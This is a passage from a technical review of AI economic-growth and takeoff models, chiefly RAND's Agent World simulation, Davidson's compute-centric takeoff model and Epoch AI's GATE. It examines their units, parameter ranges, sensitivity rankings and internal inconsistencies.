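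The regression is also hard to reconcile with his equation. If technology starts at 1 and quadruples, changing the exponent by 0.03 alters the output of ideas by only 4 percent. The effect would be larger only if technology started at a much higher number, and the report does not give the starting level. In this part of the model, the sensitivity therefore depends on the units the simulation uses to measure technology.

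### What χ measures

Sytsma measures compute in petaFLOP-days. One is the work done by a machine that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A full-time US federal employee works 2,087 hours a year. An AI that matches the brain at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, therefore uses

$$\frac{2{,}087 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15}}{8.64 \times 10^{19}} \approx 87 \text{ petaFLOP-days}$$

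in a working year. At $\chi = 0.01$, one worker takes 100 petaFLOP-days, so the top of the range fits one brain-level worker for a year. Every other value in the range makes workers more expensive, up to a thousand times as much at the bottom.

The simulation thus explores error in only one direction. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a hundredth of his central figure to a hundred times it, and the simulation leaves out the lower half. It also leaves out estimates from running models. Epoch AI's figure of $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, averaged over the whole day, comes to about 7 petaFLOP-days a year, or a $\chi$ of roughly 0.14. That is 14 times the top of the simulation's range, although it applies only to tasks that AI can already do. Including it would raise the simulation's highest growth rates.

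A second problem with the units affects the level of the results. A petaFLOP-day is an amount of work, but $K_c$ is a stock of machines that can do that work every day they run. To match the brain comparison, $K_c$ has to count the petaFLOP-days those machines supply in a year. Suppose that in a typical run the United States spends 5 percent of its output on compute and $\chi$ is 0.005. At \$30,000 for an H100 and a GDP of \$28 trillion, the first year's purchases alone would support almost 90 million AI workers, about half the US labour force. Each would do the work of five or six people, so output would more than double. In the study's median run, output is only 65 percent ahead after twenty years.

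If $K_c$ instead counts machines that run at a petaFLOP/s, the same purchases support about 240,000 workers, which fits the slow initial growth better. But each worker would then need at least 100 such machines running day and night, 420 times the brain estimate. The report gives neither a starting stock of compute nor its price in dollars, so readers can't tell how much real hardware an AI worker in the simulation uses. The growth figures hold for the stated values of $\chi$ but are hard to translate into FLOP/s.

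### The hardware trend that could not appear

Sytsma assumes that compute prices fall 15 percent a year in all 1,000 runs, so the ranking does not include this assumption. To support the rate, he cites Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, which means prices fall 24 percent a year, and AI Impacts' much slower recent trend. His rate is close to the slow end of the published estimates.

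The price floor never takes effect, because the price in 2045 is still 3.9 percent of its 2025 level. If price-performance improved by 49 percent a year, the most recent measured rate, the price would reach the floor around 2036.

The next table estimates how much the faster trend would have added by comparing improvement of 49 percent a year with Sytsma's assumption. The estimates use his equations, with $\eta$ at the middle of its range, output growing 2 percent a year and compute depreciating 15 percent a year. They leave out the small contribution of hardware that existed in 2025.

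| Year | Compute stock | $\chi$ | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 6.4 times | 3.7 times | 24 times |
| 2040 | 10 times | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 2045 | 6.3 times | 2.1 times | 13 times |
| 2045, without the floor | 66 times | 13 times | 900 times |

Varying the investment share across its range changes the number of AI workers 33-fold, so in 2040 the hardware trend would have mattered about as much as this second-ranked input. By 2045, with the price at its floor, the trend's effect would fall between those of AI workers' productivity (a factor of 10) and AI researchers' productivity (a factor of 20). Without the floor, it would come close to the thousandfold range of $\chi$.

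The link from prices to $\chi$ explains much of this effect. If compute per worker did not depend on prices, the faster trend would add a factor of 6.3 by 2045 instead of 13. At $\eta = 1$, it would add a factor of almost 25. These estimates leave out the extra output from more AI workers, part of which would be reinvested in compute, so the effect would be larger in a full simulation.

### The investment share

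Sytsma bases his lower limit for the second-ranked input, 0.3 percent of world output, on cloud spending. At the end of 2024, companies around the world were spending about \$360 billion a year on cloud services, or 0.36 percent of world output. This is a rough stand-in, since it covers many services besides AI and pays for staff and electricity as well as hardware. The upper limit of 10 percent represents something like a wartime mobilisation.

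Epoch AI's sales figures measure the purchases directly. At the end of 2025, purchases were running at \$240 billion a year, or 0.24 percent of world output. If they kept growing 1.7-fold a year, they would pass \$400 billion, or 0.4 percent, by the end of 2026, which is still near the bottom of the range. Counting buildings and power equipment would raise the figure.

But the model uses US data for population and research. The same \$400 billion would be almost 1.5 percent of US GDP, though this overestimates the national share because some of the chips go to other countries. In 2023, Goldman Sachs expected US investment in AI to approach 1 percent of GDP by 2030 (Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*). The United States may already be at or above that level.

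Each run keeps the same investment share from 2025 to 2045. With ordinary draws, the economy spends more than 1 percent of output on compute from the first year in 93 percent of runs, and more than 5 percent, or about \$1.4 trillion in the United States, in half of them. With log draws, 66 percent of runs exceed 1 percent. A share that started at its actual value and rose over time would delay much of the growth in the simulation. It would also make the investment share matter less in the early years, when spending is already known.

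### Would another method give a different ranking?

Other fields usually rank inputs with Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the result. The first-order index of an input $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ now stands for the model's result. It is the fraction of the variance that one would expect to remove by learning the true value of $X_i$. The total index, $T_i$, is the fraction that would remain if every input except $X_i$ were known. With independent inputs, the difference between the two measures interactions, the effects that an input has only in combination with others.

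The percentages in the table of ranges above are first-order Sobol indices for the logarithm of AI labour. There are no interactions on that scale, so the total indices are the same. The number of AI workers is a product of the inputs, so its variance does include interactions. With ordinary draws, $\chi$ alone accounts for 30 percent of the variance in AI production labour, the investment share for 27 percent, $\omega$ for 20 percent and interactions for the remaining 23 percent. Growth rates follow the logarithm more closely once AI workers outnumber people, but ranking the inputs by their effect on output in dollars could give a less clear-cut answer from the same runs.

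Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models*, proposed using Sobol indices to rank parameters in economics. Friedl, Kübler and colleagues (2021), in *Deep uncertainty quantification*, applied them to a model of climate and the economy. They found that most of the variation in the estimated cost of carbon emissions came from the inputs for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and how much damage warming does. Computing Sobol indices often takes thousands of model runs or more, but RAND's model is simple enough that it could easily be run that many times.

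With Sobol indices, the ranking would still depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Bénard and colleagues note that, for independent inputs, basic permutation importance converges to twice the total Sobol index before division by the variance. The factor of two arises because the shuffled and true values are separate draws. RAND's method therefore already approximates a Sobol ranking. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, stress that analysts must first choose a probability distribution for the inputs, and they cite work in which a different choice changed the order of the indices.

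Hart and Gremaud also offer a way to test this. Their method gives some of the existing runs more weight and others less, as if the inputs had come from a slightly different distribution, and searches for the weights that change an index most. It needs no new runs, so Sytsma's 1,000 would be enough. But it cannot add values outside the original ranges, so it could not show what happens when AI workers need less compute than the brain estimate. To cover such cases, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) suggests starting with a wide interval and giving more probability to values near the best guess. For $\chi$, such an interval would extend to both sides of 0.01.

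Variance also gives great weight to extreme runs, which are common in a model where growth can explode. The PAWN method avoids this by fixing one input and measuring the largest distance between the resulting cumulative distribution of outcomes and the original one. An input that separates ordinary growth from slightly faster growth can then rank above one that matters only in a few runaway cases. Tang and Pianosi applied the method to three climate models in *An input–output sensitivity analysis of climate–economy integrated assessment models*.

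In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) criticise studies that change one input at a time, because with ten inputs such a test leaves more than 99.75 percent of the possible combinations unexplored. Sytsma's simulation for RAND avoids this problem by varying all nine of its inputs together. But Saltelli and colleagues also ask analysts to check whether they have inflated or deflated the ranges of their inputs, and the RAND study contains no such check.

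### What the simulation holds fixed

Sytsma describes his scenarios as boundaries, not forecasts. He warns that his highest values for agent productivity may be too optimistic, and that assuming perfect substitution between AI and people may overstate growth. He assumes that AI is safe, that displaced workers find other productive roles, and that electricity and chip factories limit the number of agents only through the ranges of his inputs. He also says that AI could be far more efficient than any of his ranges allow.

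These fixed assumptions include the ones economists disagree about most. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. It attributes the range to disagreement over whether AI can do hard, context-dependent tasks, whether institutions slow its adoption, and whether it can automate research. Every Agent World run assumes that AI can do these tasks, that institutions don't slow its adoption, and that it can automate research. If some tasks still needed people, both $\chi$ and the investment share would affect growth less.

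## How the projected date of automation moves in Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model projects when AI will be able to do the work, whereas Agent World in RAND's simulation starts with AI that already can. The projected date depends mostly on how much compute it takes to train such AI and how quickly developers can get that much. Compute per worker matters only after training, and even then it hardly matters in Davidson's best-guess scenario.

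### The loop

The central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent on the run}$$

Software here means how efficiently algorithms use chips, compared with the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a run of $10^{30}$ FLOP achieves what would have taken $10^{31}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The model includes no other kind of algorithmic progress.

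Effective compute then determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20 percent of tasks after a training run of $10^{32}$ FLOP and all of them after a training run of $10^{36}$. Davidson calls the distance between these thresholds, here four orders of magnitude, the effective FLOP gap. Takeoff is the time between AI that could automate 20 percent of tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Automating 20 percent would be enough to add about \$10 trillion a year to world output.

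In Davidson's model, AI does some of the tasks in the wider economy, in chip research and in software research. The added output pays for more chips, and the added research improves chips and algorithms. The next training run therefore has more effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks.

Partial automation speeds up research in the same way that it raised output in the bottlenecks section's worked example. Automating half the tasks multiplies the work done by at least two and at most eight. The maximum was four in the worked example, and it is higher here because Davidson sets $\rho$ at −0.5 instead of −1. Equipment also limits the gains. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would raise output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the equivalent limit is the compute available for experiments.

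Investors also respond once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, a moment Davidson calls "wake up". World spending on chips then doubles about every three years, while spending on hardware research grows 17 percent a year and spending on software research grows 25 percent. The largest training run takes a rising share of the world's chips, up to a cap.

### The main inputs

| Input | Best guess | Other values Davidson considers |
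|---|---|---|
| Training requirement, with 2020 algorithms | $10^{36}$ FLOP | $10^{33}$ and $10^{39}$; a median of $10^{31}$ in a more aggressive simulation |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 orders of magnitude | 1 (aggressive) to 8 (conservative) |
| Runtime requirement, with 2020 algorithms | $10^{16}$ FLOP/s | $10^{15}$ in a separate cost estimate |
| Hardware returns: doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research spending | 5 | |
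| Software returns, measured the same way | 1.25 | 1.6 to 3.1, if software doubles every one to two years |
| Training compute that longer thinking can replace | None | 1 to 3 orders of magnitude |

The range for software returns follows from Davidson's historical estimates. Most measurements show algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he assumes a doubling time of 2.5 years for human-level AI, as Cotra did.

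The model calculates hardware price-performance from cumulative spending on hardware research. That total had been growing about 5 percent a year. With returns of 5, meaning that each 1 percent increase in the total raises computing per dollar by about 5 percent, computing per dollar grows 25 percent a year and doubles in 2.8 years. Faster research spending takes time to have an effect because the existing total is large. Even if annual spending starts growing 17 percent a year, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10 percent a year.

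The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, or about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. People with 10 percent larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points if the relation held that far. A model ten times as large needs about a hundred times the training compute, which puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. If the hardest tasks require training on problems that last a month instead of ten seconds, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.

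A gap can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to full automation. Davidson counts a run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP as already done, which leaves 11.5 orders of magnitude to the $10^{36}$ FLOP required for full automation. He prints 7.5, which doesn't match his figures. He then lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude because he doubts that a run 300 times larger would automate a fifth of tasks.

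### What a factor of ten costs in years

Davidson expects that, without help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year after wake-up, and by 0.4 once the run's share of the world's chips stops rising. At an average of 0.5 a year, it would take eight years to grow by four orders of magnitude. In the full simulation, which includes more bottlenecks, this growth takes 12 years without AI's help and five with it.

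A simplified version of the loop shows how the inputs affect the date. Let $R$ be the number of orders of magnitude between today's largest run and full automation, $G$ the gap, and $v$ the speed from human effort alone. Suppose that AI gives no help before it automates 20 percent of tasks. After that, the automated share $a$ rises evenly with each order of magnitude, and progress speeds up by $1/(1-a)$, the minimum boost described above. The share of tasks left to people averages 0.4 during takeoff, so takeoff lasts $0.4\,G/v$ years, and

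$$\text{years to full automation} = \frac{R-G}{v} + \frac{0.4\,G}{v} = \frac{R-0.6\,G}{v}$$

With $R = 11.5$, $G = 4$ and $v = 0.5$, the formula gives full automation in 2040, 18 years after 2022, and a takeoff of 3.2 years. Davidson's comparable scenario gives 2044 and a five-year takeoff. The formula leaves out the bottlenecks that slow his simulation, but it reproduces the 2.5-fold speed-up he attributes to AI. If AI workers on the automated tasks were unlimited, the boost would be $1/(1-a)^3$ and takeoff would last one year.

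| Change | Date of full automation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both thresholds ten times higher | 2 years later | No change |
| Only the threshold for full automation ten times higher | 0.8 years later | 0.8 years longer |
| Only the 20 percent threshold ten times lower | 1.2 years earlier | 0.8 years longer |

If the gap stays the same, a higher training requirement lengthens the period when people do nearly all the research. A wider gap with the same training requirement lengthens takeoff but brings the date of automation forward, because AI starts helping with research sooner. A slower takeoff therefore comes with an earlier date, unless the training requirement is also higher.

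Each extra factor of ten also takes less time as takeoff proceeds. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the first takes 1.4 years, the second 1.0, the third 0.6 and the last 0.2. Davidson's simulations show the same acceleration. The last column below is calculated from his median doubling times, assuming that spending stays constant and the pace stays at that year's level.

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles in | Software doubles in | A tenfold gain from both takes |
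|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 5 months |

If the hardware trend were half as fast, $v$ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.45, and the simplified formula would put full automation 2.2 years later. A tenfold higher training requirement would cause about the same delay. Hardware has a modest effect because software and spending account for most of the growth.

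### Why compute per worker hardly moves the date

In the best-guess scenario, full automation requires a training run of $10^{36}$ operations. Chips that complete this run in a year operate at $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP/s, enough to then run about 3 trillion AI workers at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s each. Davidson's estimate, with some further assumptions, is 10 trillion. If each worker needed ten times as much compute, that would still leave hundreds of AI workers for every person with a job. Compute per worker would have to rise more than a thousandfold before running AI, rather than training it, limited automation.

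This result depends on the high training requirement:

| Training requirement | Workers at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s | Workers at $10^{17}$ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{36}$ FLOP | 3 trillion | 300 billion |
| $10^{31}$ FLOP | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| $10^{28}$ FLOP | 32,000 | 3,200 |

These figures count only the chips that did the training, and assume training took a year. At $10^{31}$ FLOP, there are far too few AI workers to replace everyone who does cognitive work, even if the world has ten times as many chips as the training run used. If each AI worker needs ten times as much compute, the delay then depends on how fast compute grows, as it did earlier in the report. Davidson notes that below about $10^{28}$ FLOP, there may be too few AI workers to speed up research much. An AI that takes little compute to train may also take little to run, which would reduce the effect.

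The cost of running AI could also delay its use. The full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that running a brain's worth of compute, $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, costs about \$10 an hour if an A100, an earlier Nvidia chip, costs \$1 an hour. At the $10^{16}$ FLOP/s used in the model, it would cost \$100 an hour, more than most people earn. Davidson expects prices to fall before AI can do the work, which is reasonable if that happens in the 2040s but less so if it happens this decade.

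Compute per worker matters more if developers can use extra running compute to make up for less training compute. OpenAI found that on maths problems, picking the best of 100 solutions improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Suppose a training run of $10^{34}$ FLOP produces AI that falls short of full automation, but developers have enough chips to run 100 billion fully capable AI workers. By letting the weaker AI think longer, they might get the output of a billion fully capable ones. Davidson finds that including this option brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. Higher compute per worker would use up some of the spare chips and could reduce that gain.

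### What the simulations give

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input from between its conservative and aggressive values, with half the draws on each side of the best guess. Some inputs were correlated, so that a high training requirement tended to come with a wide gap. He also redrew combinations in which AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. A second set of runs used a lower distribution for the training requirement.

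| Percentile | Date, median requirement $10^{36}$ | Date, median requirement $10^{31}$ | Takeoff, $10^{36}$ | Takeoff, $10^{31}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90th | After 2100 | 2054.9 | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

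The takeoff lengths cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100, which 89 percent of runs in the main set do, according to the interactive model's *Monte Carlo analysis*. Another page of the same site, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff length of 3.6 years, so small changes in settings can shift the results by a year or two.

Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude makes the median automation date 9.6 years earlier, or 1.9 years for each factor of ten, which is close to the simplified formula's result. It shortens the median takeoff by only 1.2 years. The date moves much more in the slower runs, by 26 years at the 80th percentile.

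Davidson also varied each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranks the training requirement first and the gap second by their effect on the length of takeoff. They are followed by how much doubling research effort speeds up research, software returns, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how strongly human tasks hold back research, and the amount of training compute that longer thinking can replace. His list includes neither compute per worker nor hardware returns. As with RAND's ranking, the order depends partly on the range used for each input.

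The training requirement ranks first for the length of takeoff, even though it affects only the date in the formula. If AI is easy to train, the largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can cross much of the gap quickly by raising that share. A low requirement also rules out a wide gap.

| Change | Date of full automation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
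| Software improves faster than the 2.5-year assumption | 2 to 5 years earlier | Shorter |
| Longer thinking replaces some training compute | About 5 years earlier | |
| No AI help with research or output | About 6 years later | 12 years instead of 5 |
| Gap of 2 instead of 4, ignoring AI's help | | 2 to 3 years instead of 8 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | | Median of 3 years instead of 4 |

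These effects come from different versions of the model, so they do not add up.

### Biological anchors

Davidson's training requirements come mostly from Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train AI that could transform the economy by comparing the training to a brain's learning, or to the evolution that produced brains. She then projected when someone could afford that much compute. Her estimates span many orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how long an AI has to work on a problem before it gets useful feedback.

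In Cotra's projection, hardware and software each double every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest run grows only 3 percent a year after reaching about \$200 billion. From then on, effective compute takes almost four years to grow tenfold. An error of five orders of magnitude therefore moves the date by about 20 years.

| Training requirement | Gap in Davidson's model | Date with biological anchors | Date in Davidson's model |
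|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{33}$ FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| $10^{36}$ FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| $10^{39}$ FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Between the last two rows, each factor of ten delays automation by four years with biological anchors and by two in Davidson's model. (His table gives the difference in the last row as eight years, but the dates are 12 years apart.) The delay is shorter in Davidson's model partly because AI speeds up research and partly because spending grows faster. The wider gap in the last row also shortens it, because AI starts contributing earlier than it would with a gap of four.

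In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think AI could transform the economy by automating AI research first. She also thought it more likely that training on short problems would be enough, which lowers the compute requirement.

### When growth in computing slows

In Davidson's model, the last orders of magnitude take few years because AI helps achieve them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) leaves out that help and finds the opposite pattern. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

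They assume that the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ how much more progress extra experiments bring. If experimental compute grows steadily at a rate $g$, algorithms end up improving at $(\lambda/\beta)\,g$. If training compute grows at the same rate, and 1 percent more of it lengthens the time horizon by $\varepsilon$ percent, the horizon grows at

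$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. A slowdown affects the horizon in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

This requires $\varepsilon$ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has, because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. They checked this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. A single value of $\varepsilon$ explained 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95 percent after they adjusted for inefficient training. But the check covers only two families, and the gains seem to level off in the largest models.

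The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, reported by *The Information* in 2025, and assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Compute grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and then slows. With this slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

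Later milestones are delayed more because more of the wait comes after the slowdown. If growth halves in a given year, a milestone due one year later arrives a year late, and one due four years later arrives four years late. Allowing for the levelling-off lengthens the delays further, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability.

Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The result depends mainly on the assumption that more AI researchers can't speed up algorithmic progress without more computing for experiments. If they can, as in Davidson's model, a slowdown in chips delays progress much less once AI does most of the research. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily researchers can replace computing, described earlier, were too uncertain to show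 which assumption is right.

### Criticisms and replies

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of one reviewer's comments that Davidson published, addresses the model's weakest input, the gap between the easiest and the hardest jobs to automate. The reviewer argues that differences in skill within one field, such as between weak and strong Go players, reveal little about this gap. Several of Davidson's estimates of the gap are also lower limits, so the best summary of them is the highest, not their average. Both points suggest a wider gap and so a longer takeoff. Davidson's main argument for a smaller gap is that it is hard to automate only part of a job, so AI may not be widely useful until it can do nearly everything.

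The reviewer also doubts that better software multiplies compute by a fixed factor. In one comparison, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute. Extrapolating that trend from $10^{24}$ to $10^{36}$ FLOP implies that Davidson's model underestimates the improvement about 150-fold. If each factor of ten moves the date by two years, full automation would come more than four years earlier, and three such advances would bring it forward by 13 years. But these estimates extend a comparison of only two designs over 12 orders of magnitude of compute.

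Delays in putting AI to use would instead make the date later. The model assumes that AI starts work as soon as it is capable enough and there are chips to run it. Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. His one-year limit on how long firms may need to adapt also accounts for part of the delay, because it narrows the gap. The reviewer replies that progress can't accelerate without limit unless these delays shrink towards zero, and that narrowing the gap does not capture this effect. Kannegieter gives five arguments for dates later than Davidson's median.

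Davidson adjusts his forecast for what the model leaves out. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because capabilities could jump suddenly, and otherwise lengthens takeoff by about 30 percent. His median takeoff stays at three years, but his 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20. He chose the size of these adjustments by judgement rather than calculating it from the model.

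Davidson ranks the inputs by changing one at a time, a weakness that Saltelli and colleagues criticise in other studies. The reviewer asks for each input's effect averaged over the possible values of the others, and for the effects of pairs of inputs. The training requirement and the gap are an obvious pair, because a low requirement limits how wide the gap can be.

The reviewer also suggests starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following decade. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, likewise call for testing influential models independently and comparing their predictions with what happens. Some of these comparisons are already possible.

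### What has changed since 2023

Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson assumed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Combined with their estimate of a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. Davidson expected 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, falling to 0.4. Much of this trend predates his report, so part of his error was expecting a slowdown too soon.

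Davidson's software assumption now looks the most out of date. His 2.5-year doubling time means 1.3-fold growth a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold growth a year from time horizons. Their 95 percent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so even its low end is well above Davidson's figure.

If growth is 12-fold a year from 2022, the simplified formula gives full automation around 2030 instead of 2040, with a takeoff of about a year and a half. A tenfold higher training requirement then delays that date by 11 months instead of two years. If growth falls to 0.5 orders of magnitude a year in 2028, full automation moves to 2033. Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that compute-centric models now have central estimates in the 2030s.

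These recalculated dates still use Davidson's thresholds of $10^{32}$ and $10^{36}$ FLOP, and faster growth is not evidence that those thresholds are right. Full automation has not arrived as of October 2026, which rules out a few percent of his main runs and roughly 9 percent of those with the lower requirement. The early surge in spending also leaves developers less room to increase the largest run's share of the world's chips later. In Davidson's model, such an increase is one of the main ways a takeoff can be over within a year.

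## What changes when investment and hardware progress respond

RAND's simulation fixes the share of investment that goes to compute for twenty years, and Davidson's model makes spending grow at preset rates once investors take notice of AI. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model, a simulated planner's choices determine both spending and hardware prices. Changing the assumed compute per worker can therefore change how many chips the economy buys, as well as how many workers those chips support.

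The planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. It looks for the plan with the highest value of

$$\int_0^\infty u(c_t)\,e^{-(\beta-g_L)t}\,dt, \qquad u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

where $c$ is consumption per person, $u$ is its value to that person, $g_L$ is population growth and $\beta$ is the discount rate, 5 percent a year by default. The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Its default is 1.45, with a range from 1 to 6.

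Investment depends heavily on where $\eta$ falls in that range. If AI makes people ten times richer, an extra dollar will be worth 1/28 as much to them as a dollar is today at the default $\eta$, a tenth as much at $\eta = 1$, and a millionth as much at $\eta = 6$. A planner with a high $\eta$ has little reason to give up consumption now for an automated economy later, however cheap AI workers become.

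### How research makes chips cheaper

Let $H$ be price-performance, here in FLOP per year for each dollar of hardware, and $I$ the yearly spending on hardware research. Price-performance then grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta\, I^{\lambda}\, H^{-\phi}\;\frac{\log H_{\max}-\log H}{\log H_{\max}-\log H_0}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ represents crowding. At the default of 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10 percent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same talent. The exponent $\phi$ represents how improvements become harder to find as chips get better. The fraction at the end slows progress as chips approach a ceiling, $H_{\max}$.

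Epoch AI chooses the constant $\theta$ so that price-performance initially doubles every 2.5 years, with a range of 2 to 3 years. The initial doubling time is therefore an input, and the model calculates later ones. Epoch AI's newest measurement of the current doubling time is 1.7 years, which is below that range. If research spending grew steadily and there were no ceiling, price-performance would grow $\lambda/\phi$ times as fast as spending. Epoch AI calls this ratio the returns to research and takes its value of 5.2 from Davidson, so research spending would have to grow about 5 percent a year to sustain a 2.5-year doubling time.

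The ceiling on chip price-performance makes the trend much harder to sustain. By default, the ceiling is 100,000 times today's level, and each tenfold gain lowers the growth rate by a fifth of its initial value. To keep price-performance doubling every 2.5 years, research spending has to grow about 25 percent a year at first, and faster later.

The table gives solutions of the equation for constant research spending, except where noted.

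| Assumption | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 2.5 years, for comparison | 16x | 256x |
| Defaults | 11x | 65x |
| Ceiling 100 times lower | 9x | 39x |
| Ceiling 100 times higher | 12x | 83x |
| Returns of 1.8 instead of 5.2 | 10x | 47x |
| Ten times the research spending | 22x | 190x |

The ceiling and the returns matter little in the first decade. Crowding matters more, at least if the planner spends much more on research. With ten times the spending and returns still at 5.2, price-performance improves about 120-fold in twenty years if $\lambda$ is 0.06, the bottom of its range, and about 7,000-fold if it is 1, the top. A modeller who wants a faster or slower hardware trend in GATE has to decide how much extra research spending achieves, which nobody has measured well. The default for $\lambda$ starts from an estimate of 0.4 for the chess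 program Stockfish, which Epoch AI multiplies by 0.35 to convert extra spending into extra research labour.

That adjustment causes a discrepancy, because the appendix of *GATE* divides the unadjusted 0.4 by 5.2 to find $\phi$, while the growth equation uses the adjusted 0.14. The returns in the equation are therefore 1.8, as in the fifth row of the table. The same slip lowers the returns to software research from 1.25 to 0.44. According to Epoch AI's documentation, progress accelerates when returns are above 1 and slows down, even as investment grows, when they are below 1, so the slip changes software progress from accelerating to slowing down.

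Epoch AI derives the ceiling from the maximum energy efficiency of current chip technology and electricity at a cent per kilowatt-hour. It uses the limit for 4-bit arithmetic, although the starting value is the H100's speed at 16 bits. Using the 16-bit limit would lower the ceiling about tenfold and reduce the 20-year gain from 65-fold to 53-fold, a small change compared with the uncertainty about crowding.

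### The price of building fast

Money also buys less hardware when the planner tries to install it quickly. The stock of computing power, $Q$, follows

$$\dot Q = I_q H - \delta Q, \qquad I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi a H}\left[\left(1+\frac{a\,I_q H}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

Here $I_q$ is what the new chips would cost at the normal price, and $I_Q$ is what the planner pays. The stock loses $\delta = 30$ percent a year, a rate based on failures of graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer between 2012 and 2019. The timescale $a$ is 2 years, about as long as it takes to build a chip factory and start production. The exponent $\chi$ is 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, because few companies can supply the specialised equipment and materials.

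| Growth of the stock in a year | Price multiple, $\chi = 3$ | $\chi = 4$ (default) | $\chi = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only replacing losses | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 percent | 3.1 | 5.8 | 11 |
| Doubling | 4.3 | 9.9 | 24 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4 | 14 | 39 |

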